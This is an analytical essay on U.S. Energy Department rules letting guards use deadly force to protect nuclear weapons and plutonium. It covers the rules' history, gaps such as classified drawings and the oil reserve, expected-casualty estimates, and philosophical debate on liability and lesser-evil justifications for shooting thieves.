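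A fixed site gives its guards several chances to notice a theft. The Department of Energy's *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026), which replaced the 2023 order, calls for access controls, surveillance, portal monitors that screen people leaving, and periodic inventories. Inventories can reveal a slow theft by an employee weeks after it began. A convoy has no fence, and any driver may lawfully pull up alongside it. The first clear sign of a theft may be the attack itself, which leaves the agents little time to shout a warning or try lesser means. The "extreme necessity" standard is the same in both settings, but circumstances on the highway will meet it sooner.

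Pursuing a hijacker is also harder than pursuing a thief inside a plant, because the hijacker is already on a public road and does not have to get out through a perimeter. The 2026 order requires each site to write procedures for "fresh pursuit", an immediate chase that may cross from one police jurisdiction into another.

The words "unauthorized control" probably matter most for recapture. Hijackers who take a truck and hold it at a rest stop have unauthorized control of the cargo for as long as they keep it, even if the theft itself is arguably complete. The agents may therefore use deadly force to take the truck back if nothing less will work. They may also shoot to stop the hijackers from escaping. Unlike the Pentagon's directive, Part 1047 has no separate rule about firing at vehicles, so an agent who shoots at the driver has to justify the shot under the ordinary grounds. The department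 has long treated recovery as part of protection. Its *Physical Protection of Special Nuclear Materials* (1979) described a system meant to counteract theft partly by starting the recovery of whatever the thief took.

The department's one recent amendment to part 1047 also concerned convoys, and it did not change the section on deadly force (Federal Register, 2015). It let federally employed protective force officers arrest people without a warrant for assaulting, resisting or impeding a federal officer. The crimes already listed in the rule mostly involved government property or the Atomic Energy Act. The department skipped the usual public comment, citing ongoing shipments and "the extraordinary sensitivity of the cargo".

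### Bomb designs and other things the rule leaves out

Part 1047 applies to guards who protect nuclear weapons, special nuclear material, classified matter, nuclear facilities and related property. Classified matter includes documents and objects that reveal how a weapon works. Guards may also make arrests for unlawfully communicating, receiving or tampering with Restricted Data, which is secret information about designing nuclear weapons and producing the material for them. But theft of classified matter is not among the grounds for deadly force. If a guard sees a technician leaving with a drive full of warhead drawings, the guard may order him to stop, wrestle him to the ground and arrest him for a felony, but may not shoot him just to stop him from escaping with the drawings.

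The second half of the apprehension clause gives only weak support for using deadly force against someone fleeing with bomb designs, on the theory that the thief "otherwise indicates" a significant threat to life. The clause concerns a threat that becomes serious unless the suspect is caught without delay, and a buyer of the designs would still need plutonium or enriched uranium, and probably years of work. The footnote doesn't help, because it applies only to offenses under the other four grounds. The drafters are also very unlikely to have forgotten about secrets when they wrote the deadly force provisions, since they included classified matter in their description of what the guards protect and Restricted Data in their list of crimes for arrest.

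The department did not explain in the regulation why it left out information. One likely reason is that a drawing cannot explode, although a lump of plutonium cannot explode by itself either. Another is that shooting a man who holds one copy may not keep the secret from getting out. The Army's 1983 rule, two years older, did cover vital information.

Whether a guard may shoot can depend on small physical facts. The shape of a bomb core is secret, but the core itself is plutonium, so a guard may shoot a thief who takes it if there is enough plutonium in the room. The guard may not shoot a thief who takes a secret component containing no nuclear material, because the component is neither a weapon nor special nuclear material. The case of a thief who runs out of a plutonium vault with drawings is less clear, because the guard may reasonably believe he has plutonium as well.

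Section 1047.7 also omits chemical and radiological material and select agents, which the 2026 order lists among the assets that sites must protect. A guard at an Energy Department laboratory could shoot a man stealing anthrax only if the theft put somebody in imminent danger or the man threatened life in some other way. At an Army laboratory, the Pentagon's rule on inherently dangerous property could cover the same theft.

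The 2026 order requires each contractor to write site-specific rules of engagement that consider the protected assets and set clear conditions for deadly force. These rules can be stricter than part 1047, but a site could not properly use them to add classified drawings to that regulation's list. The list is closed, and the order requires contractors to implement part 1047. Section 161k also requires the Attorney General to approve the guidelines that govern these guards.

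### The oil reserve

The department also guards the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the government's emergency stock of crude oil. Guards there follow 10 CFR part 1049, *Limited Arrest Authority and Use of Force by Protective Force Officers* (1991), which the department published six years after part 1047.

Under part 1049, a guard at the Strategic Petroleum Reserve may use deadly force only in "exigent circumstances", when he reasonably believes it necessary to protect himself, or another person in or on the reserve, from an imminent threat of death or serious bodily harm. The rule has no clause for theft, sabotage or fleeing suspects. If saboteurs set out to wreck an unmanned pump, the guards may use ordinary force to arrest them but may not shoot them to save the pump. If workers were inside the building, the guards could shoot to protect the workers. The reserve is worth billions of dollars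 and matters to national security, so value and strategic importance evidently don't explain why guards may shoot to protect plutonium.

Part 1049 is stricter about escape than the ordinary law for police. But it ends with a disclaimer that it is internal guidance and does not limit the guards' "otherwise lawful activities." A guard who shot an escaping murderer might therefore have a defense under general law, even though Part 1049 did not permit the shooting.

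### Proposals in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, President Trump ordered several agencies to put expiry dates on their energy regulations. The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating*, published on May 29, 2026, would have added expiry dates to 28 parts of its regulations, including those issued under the Atomic Energy Act. Part 1046, which sets training and fitness standards for the guards, was among them, with a five-year expiry date, but Parts 1047 and 1049 were not. The department said it had left out regulations that Congress required or that it needed to carry out its statutory duties, but it did not explain individual omissions. Part 1049 rests on a different statute, which the President's order did not name.

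The department withdrew the direct final rule on July 9 after receiving adverse comments, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026). An identical proposal remained pending. If the department adopted it, the rule on deadly force would still have no expiry date, but the standards for training the people who apply that rule would lapse after five years unless the department renewed them.

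## How fear of nuclear theft shaped the exceptions

The Energy Department published its rule in 1985, after more than ten years of public worry that terrorists might steal the materials for a nuclear bomb. That worry largely explains the department's exception, and its officials gave terrorism as their reason. It explains the Pentagon's exception less well, because the Pentagon had a directive on the use of force before any of the famous alarms of the 1970s.

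### The directive of May 1969

When the Department of Defense reissued its directive in 1992, it listed the previous edition as *Use of Force by Personnel Engaged in Law Enforcement and Security Duties*, dated May 10, 1969. The 1969 edition came more than three years before the attack on the Munich Olympics and five years before the book that did most to publicize nuclear theft.

The best evidence that the 1969 edition let guards shoot thieves is the clause on vital property and information in the Army's 1983 rule. The date alone doesn't prove it. The Army said its rule implemented a Pentagon directive, which the published text numbers 5210.65. That number is almost certainly a slip for 5210.56, because the Army gave its rule exactly the title of the 1969 directive. The Army later dated the rule's publication to April 21, 1983, nine years before the Pentagon's next edition, so it was carrying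 out the 1969 directive, perhaps as amended. The Army's lawyers must at least have thought the clause was compatible with that directive, and they probably took the idea from it.

The exact limits of the 1969 exception remain uncertain because the Army may have added detail to what the Pentagon wrote. The reasons for the exception also have to be inferred. The Army's clause covered espionage as well as theft, which suggests more fear of foreign agents than of a gang building its own bomb.

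On January 10, 1969, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then ran the bomb plants and regulated the private nuclear industry, sent Congress a bill to increase the penalties for "unauthorized diversion" of special nuclear material, according to a hearing record of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Diversion means taking material away from its authorized use, and the thief may well be an employee. The bill would also have made life imprisonment the maximum penalty for certain offenses. This was more lenient than the Atomic Energy Act, which had allowed death sentences for some atomic crimes.

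The rules on when the commission's own guards could shoot are less clear. In 1985 the Energy Department, which had inherited the bomb plants, described its new rule as the "formalization of a uniform policy" and mentioned no earlier national rule. Before then, the plants presumably followed instructions that were informal or varied from site to site.

### Why plutonium became a public worry

In the early 1970s the nuclear industry wanted to recycle plutonium. Every power reactor makes some plutonium as it runs, but the plutonium comes out mixed with waste so radioactive that anyone handling it needs massive lead containers. *Policing Plutonium* (Ayres 1975), a Harvard law review article, explained how recycling would remove this protection against theft. Factories would separate the plutonium and ship it to fuel plants, which would combine it with uranium and send the new fuel to reactors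 for storage and use. A thief would have a chance at every stage, and one person or a small group could carry the containers of separated plutonium.

The commission had relied mainly on bookkeeping to protect this material. A plant compared the amount it should have had with the amount it measured, and called the difference "material unaccounted for". Some difference is normal, because nobody can measure every gram left in pipes and filters. The commission set a limit of 0.5 percent for plutonium. A plant that handled 1,200 kilograms between inventories could have lost six kilograms, about the amount in the Nagasaki bomb, without exceeding the limit. Ayres pointed out that a careful employee could accumulate enough for a bomb this way. He added that an inventory would do nothing to stop an armed gang.

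A real case had already shown how little accounting records could prove about a suspected theft. In the mid-1960s, enough highly enriched uranium to make several bombs was unaccounted for at the Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC) plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania. Some officials came to suspect that the uranium had gone to Israel, but the government never proved that anyone had stolen it. Most of the public learned of these suspicions only in the later 1970s, so the case probably influenced officials before it influenced voters.

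Other events made an armed theft easier to imagine. In 1970 someone threatened to destroy Orlando, Florida, with a hydrogen bomb, and the culprit was a schoolboy. In September 1972 Palestinian gunmen took Israeli athletes hostage at the Munich Olympics, and eleven Israelis died. The attack showed that a small, disciplined group would take on a government in public and accept its own destruction. In 1973 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported weak barriers and ineffective guard patrols at private plants holding bomb material.

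Mason Willrich, a law professor, and Theodore Taylor, who had designed nuclear weapons for the government, published *Nuclear Theft: Risks and Safeguards* in 1974. Taylor's background gave weight to their claim that a small group with stolen material could build a crude bomb. Barton (1981), in *The Civil Liberties Implications of a Nuclear Emergency*, credited the book with creating "great interest in tightening up the nuclear safeguards system". In the spring of 1974, a group of consultants under David Rosenbaum told the commission that its rules were still inadequate, although it had recently strengthened them.

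This criticism soon affected the decision on plutonium recycling. The AEC published a draft study of recycling in August 1974, which the President's Council on Environmental Quality and others criticized. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which replaced the AEC as regulator of private industry, decided to rewrite the section on safeguards. It wanted a full assessment of theft and sabotage before deciding whether to allow large-scale recycling.

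### Guards at private plants

The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 created the NRC and gave it an office responsible for safeguards. A provision of the act also led to the NRC's *Security Agency Study*, on who should guard private nuclear plants. One option was a federal guard force, but the companies kept their own guards and, as Barton described the system in 1981, had to call the local police if something happened.

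The NRC did require much stronger defenses. *Tougher security at N-plants*, a February 1977 newspaper report, said that plants would have to withstand "several" trained terrorists with automatic weapons. An official estimated the cost at about $2 million for each of the 69 plants then licensed or planned. The report also said that guards would have authority to "shoot to kill if necessary". Bernard Rusche, who headed reactor regulation, said the purpose was to keep terrorists from blowing up reactors or releasing radioactivity. The main danger at a power plant was sabotage, since spent fuel is hard to steal.

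The phrase "shoot to kill" made the change sound more radical than it was. As codified, the NRC's regulation required guards to counter the force directed at them, and to use deadly force when they reasonably believed it necessary to defend themselves or others. That is close to the ordinary rule described in the first section. Fear of nuclear terrorism led the NRC to put more and better-armed guards at its plants, but not to let them kill to protect property. That fear alone therefore cannot explain why the Energy Department later went further.

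Even this limited rule worried the companies. Uhrig (1979), of Florida Power & Light, wrote in *Domestic Safeguards in the Nuclear Industry* that the requirement to defend plants with deadly force had no adequate legal basis. He also thought the rules were vague about catching, holding and pursuing intruders. His concern was reasonable, because a company guard usually had no police powers and could be sued or prosecuted under state law for a mistake that a policeman might not be punished for. The NRC told a correspondent with similar doubts that it knew of no active effort in Congress to pass a federal trespass law for nuclear facilities. It said it would want more evidence before supporting one, because such a law would intrude on matters traditionally left to the states.

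Guard quality also remained a problem. *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Security Programs*, a summary of a congressional audit, called the NRC's new regulations an improvement but said the agency still needed to do more about hiring and training guards. Training matters to any rule on deadly force because a badly trained guard with a semi-automatic rifle may stop a terrorist but is also more likely to shoot someone harmless, such as a lost delivery driver.

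### The civil-liberties reply

The lawyers who objected to these measures mostly had concerns other than shooting. Ayres accepted that existing safeguards were inadequate and wrote that "preparations for the use of force to repel attacks" were necessary. His section headings cover employee investigations, wiretapping, emergency searches and martial law, but not armed guards.

Ayres argued that plutonium recycling would lead the government to intrude on people who had stolen nothing. Anyone might be a plutonium thief, so the government would have reason to suspect everyone. Congress had just let the AEC investigate the "character, associations, and loyalty" of people working with nuclear material. At the Kerr-McGee fuel plant in Oklahoma, workers had to take lie detector tests that included questions about union membership, antinuclear activity and affairs with colleagues. Those who refused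 got menial jobs. If thieves did get away with plutonium, Ayres expected officials to search whole cities without proper warrants, and judges to allow it. He wanted the government to consider these effects before it approved recycling, since afterwards they would seem unavoidable.

There is a good case for Ayres's priorities, because investigations would affect thousands of employees every year, whereas a guard might never meet a thief. His reasoning also contained the best argument for using deadly force to protect property, although he did not use it that way. He thought one misuse of plutonium could be many times deadlier than any other dangerous act the law tries to prevent. Anyone who believes that will find it hard to argue that a guard must let a plutonium thief escape.

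John Barton, a law professor at Stanford, wrote a paper for the NRC, *Intensified Nuclear Safeguards and Civil Liberties*, dated October 31, 1975, two weeks after a conference on the same subject. The paper remained unpublished, and what it said about guards shooting never became part of the public debate. In his 1981 article, Barton expected that a theft or hostage-taking at a nuclear site could lead to "combat action and the use of deadly force". He added that even a misunderstanding could have that result if an innocent person approached a plant. Any rule that lets guards shoot, including in self-defense, carries this risk. But a rule that also lets them shoot to protect property makes a fatal mistake more likely, since a guard who need not wait for a threat to life has less time to discover that the person is innocent.

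Barton also worried about precedent. In an emergency the government might do things that came close to violating people's rights. Officials would remember this, and courts might then approve. On this view, a shooting rule written for one site is dangerous beyond that site, because officials can cite it when they want similar powers elsewhere.

By 1981 Barton thought the likely source of stolen material had changed. High interest rates, regulatory delays and slower growth in energy demand had held back nuclear power, and with it plutonium recycling. He now considered the serious risk to be terrorists with weapons-grade material from a military program or a foreign source. In the United States the Energy Department ran the plants that made such material for the military, and its guards received a property-based rule in 1985.

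Others briefly mentioned deadly force among the civil-liberties problems. Diamond (1981), an energy reporter at *Newsday*, listed it with security clearances, barriers and surveillance among policies that raised "far-reaching civil liberties questions". *The Non-State Adversary*, a 1977 chapter from Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, discussed the civil-liberties effects of guarding against people who might steal a weapon, or material to sell, ransom or build into a bomb.

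### The 1984 proposal

Rich (1984), an Energy Department official, wrote in *Protective Force Legal Issues* that there had been "much discussion and some controversy" about security staff arresting nonviolent demonstrators, using lethal weapons, and protecting the department's interests away from its sites. Where requirements conflicted, he thought, security staff had to put their mission first. These disputes were probably also a reason to write a rule, though a less dramatic one than terrorism. Guards who might have to shoot, and the contractors who employ them, need to know in advance what the law allows.

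On July 31, 1984, the department proposed letting guards use deadly force to protect nuclear material, and it published the final rule exactly a year later. The preamble in the Federal Register (1985) is the main record of its reasoning. The department held hearings in Washington, Denver, San Francisco, Pittsburgh and Atlanta, issued press releases, and asked guard unions and police agencies for their views. Three people testified, and the department received two written comments. All the testimony and comments came from representatives of a contractor or a guard union. The civil-liberties lawyers, who had written so much about recycling, did not take part.

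The commenters nevertheless changed the rule a good deal:

| Point | Proposal, July 1984 | Final rule, July 1985 | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Order to halt before firing | Order to halt if feasible | A warning could be dangerous, for example during an armed attack on a weapon |
| Aim | Shoot to disable | No such requirement | Police normally shoot to stop, and guards should not have to try to wound |
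| Violent crimes against others | Crime threatens death or serious injury | Danger must also be imminent | A commenter wanted imminence made explicit |
| Nuclear material | Guard must judge the exact category | Enough that he reasonably believes Category II or more is in the area or shipment | Nobody can determine the category in an emergency |
| Other "inherently dangerous property" | Covered | Dropped | Vague and unnecessary |

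Most of these changes made the rule easier for guards to follow, and some gave them more freedom to shoot. The change on nuclear material explains why the threshold depends on what is in the room rather than what the thief is carrying. The deletion of "inherently dangerous property" narrowed the rule, and it explains why Energy Department guards have no equivalent of the Pentagon's clause on such property. The department said that its clauses on weapons and nuclear material already covered everything the deleted phrase would have covered. That is true only if the phrase covered nothing but nuclear weapons and nuclear material, and then it is hard to see why the drafters included it.

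### The department's reasons

The preamble begins with terrorism. The department described an increasing threat to sites holding "classified information, nuclear materials and nuclear weapons" and called its guards the first line of human defense. It did not mention Munich or any other attack, and it cited none of the 1970s reports and books that made the danger familiar. The record does not show that anybody relied on those works when drafting the rule.

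Terrorism explains why the department wanted armed guards and clear instructions, but not why guards should be able to shoot someone who threatens nobody. Most terrorists attacking a bomb plant would be armed, so the clauses on self-defense and defense of others would cover shooting them. The department gave its reason for allowing deadly force to protect property only when it answered an objection. A commenter had argued that guards should not use deadly force to protect nuclear material because some states forbid killing merely to protect property when there is no immediate threat to life.

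The department replied that special nuclear material differs "quantitatively" from ordinary property because a thief could use it as a radiological contaminant or in an explosive device. It reasoned that stealing the material was therefore "tantamount to a 'dangerous felony'" under state laws that require one before a person may use deadly force. The central idea of the exception is that the theft itself counts as a violent crime because of what the stolen material can do.

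The department's answer to the commenter was incomplete, though. He had raised state laws that require an immediate threat to life, and the department answered with state laws that require a dangerous felony. Theft of plutonium might well be a dangerous felony without posing an immediate threat to anyone's life.

The two uses it mentioned, explosives and contamination, would also call for protecting different materials. The rule fits the first use well but the second less so. Highly enriched uranium is only slightly radioactive and would make a poor contaminant, whereas cesium-137 would make a very effective one. The deadly force clauses do not protect cesium-137, even though the department published a notice about leasing it on the same day as the rule. A rule written to prevent contamination would surely have included it.

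The department's other answer was that its guards act as federal officers, so state limits on deadly force do not properly bind them. It relied on *In re Neagle* (1890), in which the Supreme Court held that California could not try David Neagle, a deputy marshal, for shooting dead a man who was attacking the justice Neagle was protecting. The case strongly supports the view that a state may not punish a federal officer for doing his duty. But Neagle was defending a man's life, so the decision does not establish that killing to protect property can be part of that duty. Unlike Neagle, most of the department's guards worked for private contractors, a difference the department did not discuss.

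The department also claimed that the rule was consistent with *Tennessee v. Garner*, which the Supreme Court decided in March 1985, between the rule's proposal and its final version. *Garner* allows police to shoot a fleeing suspect only if they have probable cause to believe that he poses a significant threat of death or serious injury. The department's claim rests on the rule's footnote, which treats every such theft as a threat to life.

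The department gave no reasons for several important choices. It did not separately defend the clause on nuclear weapons, perhaps because no commenter objected to it. It explained why a guard need not work out the exact category of nuclear material, but not why it drew the line at Category II instead of Category I or III. The preamble listed classified information first among the things terrorists might seek, but neither the preamble nor the rule explained why it was left out of the exceptions.

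The contractors and unions also cared about what would happen to a guard after he fired his weapon. The proposal had included a provision on legal defense and reimbursement, which some commenters misunderstood. The department removed it from the regulation and promised to put the terms in a written agreement with each contractor and give every guard a copy.

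## Whether the risk of mass casualties justifies shooting a thief

The Energy Department did not spell out the moral argument behind its claim that stealing plutonium amounts to a dangerous felony. The argument seems to have five premises:

1. The object can kill a great many people.
2. Stealing it is a substantial step towards killing them.
3. Once the thief has escaped, nobody may be able to get it back in time.
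4. Nothing short of deadly force will stop him.
5. Killing him is not excessive compared with the deaths he may bring about.

If all five are true, a guard who shoots the thief is defending other people, much as if he had shot a gunman. The plutonium matters only because its theft threatens their lives, so the argument doesn't justify shooting a thief to protect gold bars, however valuable they are.

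Uwe Steinhoff's *Proportionality in Self-Defense* argues that the supreme value of life does not rule out killing in defense of property, and that people do not necessarily have a right against being killed to stop a theft. If he is right, the ordinary rule in *Katko* is too strict, and a guard would not need to appeal to the risk of mass casualties to justify shooting a thief. But his view would not explain why the law allows guards to kill to protect plutonium but not a truck, which the mass-casualty argument is meant to explain.

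### Loss of a defense capability

People often confuse the mass-casualty argument with the claim that a guard may shoot because the loss would cripple national defense, even if nobody is about to die. Suppose a thief is carrying off the only working parts for an early-warning radar. The parts can't hurt anyone, but without them the country might get no warning of an attack.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021, revised September 2026) discusses a similar case. Valerie is about to save Billy's life when Amanda attacks her. The attack will only break Valerie's finger, but it will stop her from saving Billy, and he will die. Plausibly, Valerie may use more force against Amanda than a broken finger alone would justify. How much more is uncertain, because preventing Billy's rescue may not justify as much defensive force against Amanda as killing him herself would.

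The radar thief resembles Amanda, except that Billy is already dying and the country may never be attacked, so the national-defense argument is weaker than the mass-casualty argument. The national-defense argument also applies to far more things, since fuel, maps, engineers' notebooks and spare parts all matter to national defense. The Pentagon was therefore right to stop accepting it on its own, at least if killing a thief can be justified only by protecting other people's lives.

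### How many deaths to expect

The second premise, that theft is a substantial step towards mass killing, depends partly on how likely a theft is to lead to an explosion. In *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, Bunn (2006) gave example values for a terrorist group that already has a weapon or enough material for one. He put the group's chance of making a working bomb at 40 percent and its chance of then delivering and detonating it at 70 percent, which gives a 28 percent chance of an attack. In the same example, only about one in five attempts to acquire the material succeeds, so success raises the chance of an attack from about 5.6 percent to 28 percent.

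These numbers support the second premise, but Bunn chose them for illustration. He warned that nobody can calculate the risk reliably, and cited informed estimates of the chance of an attack within a decade ranging from 1 to 50 percent. His own example gave 29 percent. No such attack has happened in the twenty years since, but that is weak evidence against his numbers, because a 29 percent risk per decade leaves about an even chance of two decades without an attack.

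A thief may also have no connection to terrorists. Bunn found no confirmed nuclear theft that terrorists appeared to have instigated, and no confirmed attack by outsiders that was clearly meant to steal nuclear weapons or material. Any estimate of the risk from a particular thief therefore has to include the chance that what he stole would reach a group capable of using it.

Estimates of deaths also vary widely, even for bombs of the same size. In *Inaccurate Prediction of Nuclear Weapons Effects*, Harney (2009) compared three models of a ten-kiloton explosion in Manhattan. The usual military model assumes that the bomb goes off at the most destructive height, and gives about 1.04 million deaths. If it goes off at street level on flat ground, the toll is about 511,000. When Harney allowed for tall buildings absorbing the blast, the toll fell to about 214,000. He thought a street-level explosion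 much more likely, because terrorists could deliver a bomb far more easily by truck than by missile. He estimated fewer than 6,500 deaths in a city of ordinary density. His totals leave out fallout, which he thought could conceivably cause more casualties than all the other effects combined if people did not take shelter or leave.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Key Planning Factors* (2011) modeled a ten-kiloton nuclear explosion at 16th and K Streets in Washington, near the White House. It estimated that 323,006 people would be injured, not counting those killed at once. The Associated Press (2012) reported the study's death toll as more than 45,000. Multiplying the number of people with each kind of injury by the laboratory's death rate for that injury gives about 73,000 later deaths with medical care and about 99,000 without it. If the 45,000 are only the immediate deaths, the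 total with care is about 118,000. According to The Washington Times (2008), witnesses before a Senate committee had put the toll of a similar explosion at roughly 100,000.

Suppose a thief is running from a vault with enough plutonium for a bomb. If the guard holds his fire, there is perhaps an even chance that the thief gets clean away. Suppose also that there is one chance in a hundred that the plutonium would then reach a group like those in Bunn's example. Both numbers are guesses. Multiplying 0.5 by 0.01 by 0.28 gives 0.0014, or about one chance in 700 that holding fire leads to a nuclear explosion. The expected number of deaths is that chance times the toll:

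| Ten-kiloton explosion | Estimated deaths | Expected deaths if the guard holds fire |
|---|---|---|
| City of ordinary density, street level (Harney) | 6,500 | 9 |
| Near the White House (The Washington Times) | 100,000 | 140 |
| 16th and K Streets, with later deaths added (from Livermore's figures) | 118,000 | 165 |
| Manhattan, street level, tall buildings (Harney) | 214,000 | 300 |
| Manhattan, street level, flat ground (Harney) | 511,000 | 715 |
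| Manhattan, most destructive height (Harney) | 1,040,000 | 1,455 |

Even the lowest estimate is nine expected deaths, compared with one if the thief is shot dead. The estimate depends more on the probabilities than on the choice of city. If the thief has only 50 grams of plutonium, the chance of a bomb might be a thousand times lower. A bomb that would kill 100,000 people would then give 0.14 expected deaths, unless the theft was one of a series.

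### Recovery and lesser means

The third premise, that the stolen material might never be recovered, is fairly safe for plutonium because one person can carry enough for a bomb. It is weaker when the guards know who the thief is and the police can surround his house. Because the premise is only that recovery might fail, the calculation needs a probability of escape.

Whether guards can stop a thief without deadly force can depend on choices the government made long before the theft. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article describes a man who destroys his own Taser when someone attacks him, leaving himself only a gun. He could hardly claim afterwards that he needed to use the gun. A government that saves money on barriers, exit searches and a second guard is in a somewhat similar position. The guard on duty didn't set the budget and may have to either shoot or let the thief go, but the government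 has less of an excuse.

The philosopher Jonas Haeg thinks such earlier choices count against defensive force only when the person posing the threat is not to blame for it. On his view, guards at a poorly equipped site may still shoot a terrorist, but killing a coerced employee would be harder to justify if a better gate would have stopped the employee.

### Tiny chances of vast harm

If a bomb would kill 100,000 people, the expected deaths exceed one whenever the chance of an attack is greater than one in 100,000. Suppose a hiker outside the fence runs away when a guard challenges him, and the guard can't catch him. The guard thinks there is one chance in 50,000 that the hiker was scouting for a plot that will succeed. Letting him go would then mean two expected deaths, so if the guard only compares expected deaths, he should shoot the hiker. If guards always shot in such cases, and their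 estimates were right, they would kill about 50,000 hikers for every bomb they prevented.

Guards could not estimate these risks accurately, because nobody can tell a chance of one in 50,000 from one in 50 million by watching a man run through the trees. A guard, or an official writing rules for guards, can also justify shooting on less and less evidence by imagining a worse disaster. If the bomb might kill a million people, a one-in-a-million chance of that happening amounts to one expected death, which equals the one death from killing the thief. The same problem would arise with any object whose theft had a tiny chance of causing vast harm, such as a virus or an AI model.

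One could allow shooting only when the expected deaths are at least, say, ten, but that only moves the threshold to one chance in 10,000. Requiring a minimum probability would be better, though any particular number would be somewhat arbitrary. The most natural objection to shooting the hiker is that he has done nothing to lose his right to life, which the calculation leaves out.

### Liability and the lesser evil

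Philosophers who write about defensive killing usually distinguish two justifications. A person is *liable* to a harm if he has no right against it in the circumstances, so the person who inflicts it does not wrong him. Someone who is trying to murder an innocent victim is liable to be killed if nothing else will save the victim. A *lesser-evil* justification applies to harming people who still have a right against the harm. The standard example is a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless somebody diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Many people think diverting the trolley is permissible, even though the one person has done nothing wrong.

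The two justifications require very different ratios of lives saved to lives lost. A victim may kill several would-be murderers to save himself, but killing someone who is not liable must prevent a *substantially* greater harm. Jeff McMahan calls these tests narrow and wide proportionality, respectively. In *The Limits of Self-Defense*, he points out that a defender who kills an innocent bystander to save one life normally fails the wide test, because the two deaths are about equally bad. Rodin (2011), in *Justifying Harm*, argues that both justifications are basically forms of proportionality that weigh the same kinds of factors in different ways.

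If a plutonium thief is liable to be killed, the guard's case is fairly easy. If he is not, the guard needs the lesser-evil justification. The 140 expected deaths make that justification look stronger than it is, because they come from a one-in-700 chance of a nuclear explosion. In the trolley case, the five will certainly die unless someone intervenes, but in about 699 of 700 such thefts, shooting the thief would save nobody from an explosion. A government could reasonably accept this if no gentler method worked, but it would be killing mostly ordinary thieves to prevent a rare catastrophe.

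Liability would make the guard's case much stronger, but philosophers disagree about what makes someone liable:

- Kimberly Ferzan requires the person to be culpable, meaning blameworthy for the threat.
- Judith Jarvis Thomson required only that he would otherwise violate the victim's right against being killed, even if he was blameless.
- McMahan and Michael Otsuka require moral responsibility for the threat, which can exist without blame, as when a careful driver loses control of her car.
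- Jonathan Quong requires the person to treat others as if they lacked rights that they really have.

Suzanne Uniacke's view is less favorable to the guard. She argues that losing the right to life depends on being an unjust *immediate* threat to someone else's life or to an interest of comparable importance. A thief leaving a vault is not yet an immediate threat to anyone's life. The usual reply is that the guard may have no later chance to stop him. This is a good argument that shooting him now is necessary, but it doesn't show that he has already lost his right to life.

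Quong warns against confusing liability with permissibility all things considered. Even if a thief is liable to be shot, and so has no right against it, shooting at him in a crowded parking lot could be wrong because it endangers other people.

### The thief's remote contribution

After a theft, an explosion usually requires several more free choices. People have to buy the plutonium, build the bomb, deliver it and decide to set it off, and any of them could stop.

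David Rodin and Adil Haque have suggested that only the person who directly poses a threat is liable, or at least liable to be killed, unless others are working with him. On this view, a thief would be liable if he belonged to the bombers' group but not if he sold to strangers. The philosopher Helen Frowe gives an example in which Annabel makes arrows, Annika poisons them, and Andy shoots them at a victim. If the victim can survive only by shooting Annabel or Annika, it seems odd to forbid it. Others take a middle position, that people who enable a killing can be liable, but under stricter conditions.

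Frowe's example is closer to the case of plutonium than the restrictive view implies, because the bombers need the material. The thief contributes more to the killing than a taxpayer contributes to an unjust war. But Annabel's arrows are already flying at a victim, while the thief may have no buyer. His remoteness from the harm matters morally, and it also makes the harm less likely, so it is easy to count the same doubt twice, once as a moral reason against shooting him and again as a lower probability of harm.

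Remoteness from any eventual killing probably does not protect a thief who knows what he has taken and either intends it for a bomb or sells it without caring how it is used, though it probably does protect someone who had no reason to think he was contributing to a killing. Most arguments about the exceptions imagine a thief who knows what he has taken, but the rules also apply to people who take something unwittingly.

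### Five people a guard might shoot

Suppose a burglar takes a heavy container from a storeroom to sell for scrap, not knowing that it holds plutonium. McMahan discusses a man whose phone a terrorist has secretly wired to a bomb. He thinks this man is not liable to be killed to stop him making a call, because he has no reason to suspect any danger. The burglar is doing wrong, but he is in much the same position with regard to the nuclear risk, unless warning labels or armed guards should have made him suspicious. The expected deaths are also lower, because he is unlikely to know any bomb makers. A guard who shouts that the container is full of plutonium may well get him to drop it, and if he keeps running, he can no longer claim ignorance.

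A driver who doesn't know that plutonium is hidden in his van has an even stronger claim against being shot. A guard could justify killing him only as the lesser evil, and the government would then owe his family compensation. Some philosophers would allow the driver to fight back, but McMahan and Frowe would not.

**A coerced employee.** Suppose a gang kidnaps a technician's daughter and demands plutonium as ransom. In *Defensive Liability Without Culpability*, Bazargan (2016) counts people who knowingly do wrongful harm under duress as "minimally responsible" threateners. On one theory, such a person is liable to some harm but not to death, so a defender who kills them needs a lesser-evil justification for the additional harm. Quong doubts that an excuse reduces the force a defender may use. He compares two muggers, one of whom acted under mild coercion, and sees no reason why their victims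 should have to treat them differently.

The technician is the least blameworthy thief on this list and possibly the most dangerous. The gang has already shown that it is organized and wants the material, so the chance that it can use the plutonium might be one in five instead of one in a hundred. With an even chance of escape, Bunn's 0.28 and a toll of 100,000, the expected deaths are 2,800. The guard may therefore have a strong lesser-evil justification for shooting someone who deserves almost no harm. Helping his daughter could not justify the technician in imposing a risk on that scale, although many fathers would do the same.

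Suppose a pacifist cuts through the outer fence to hang a banner, as real protesters have done at nuclear sites. He isn't stealing anything, so the argument fails at the second premise. A nervous guard might suspect that the banner is a trick and that the man belongs to a team of terrorists. If the chance of that is one in a thousand, and the team's chances of getting away and using the material are the same as before, the expected deaths are 14, and the calculation favors shooting. But shooting is clearly unnecessary, because there are still locked doors between the man and the vault, and the guard can arrest him, watch him or call for help.

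A thief breaks into a vault and runs off with a container that he believes holds plutonium, but the staff have filled it with lead. Although he can't hurt anyone with it, he is culpably trying to steal plutonium and has made himself look like a deadly threat. McMahan and Frowe think that people who culpably create such an appearance can be liable even when there is no real danger. A guard who knows about the lead is still not permitted to shoot him, since that would protect nobody.

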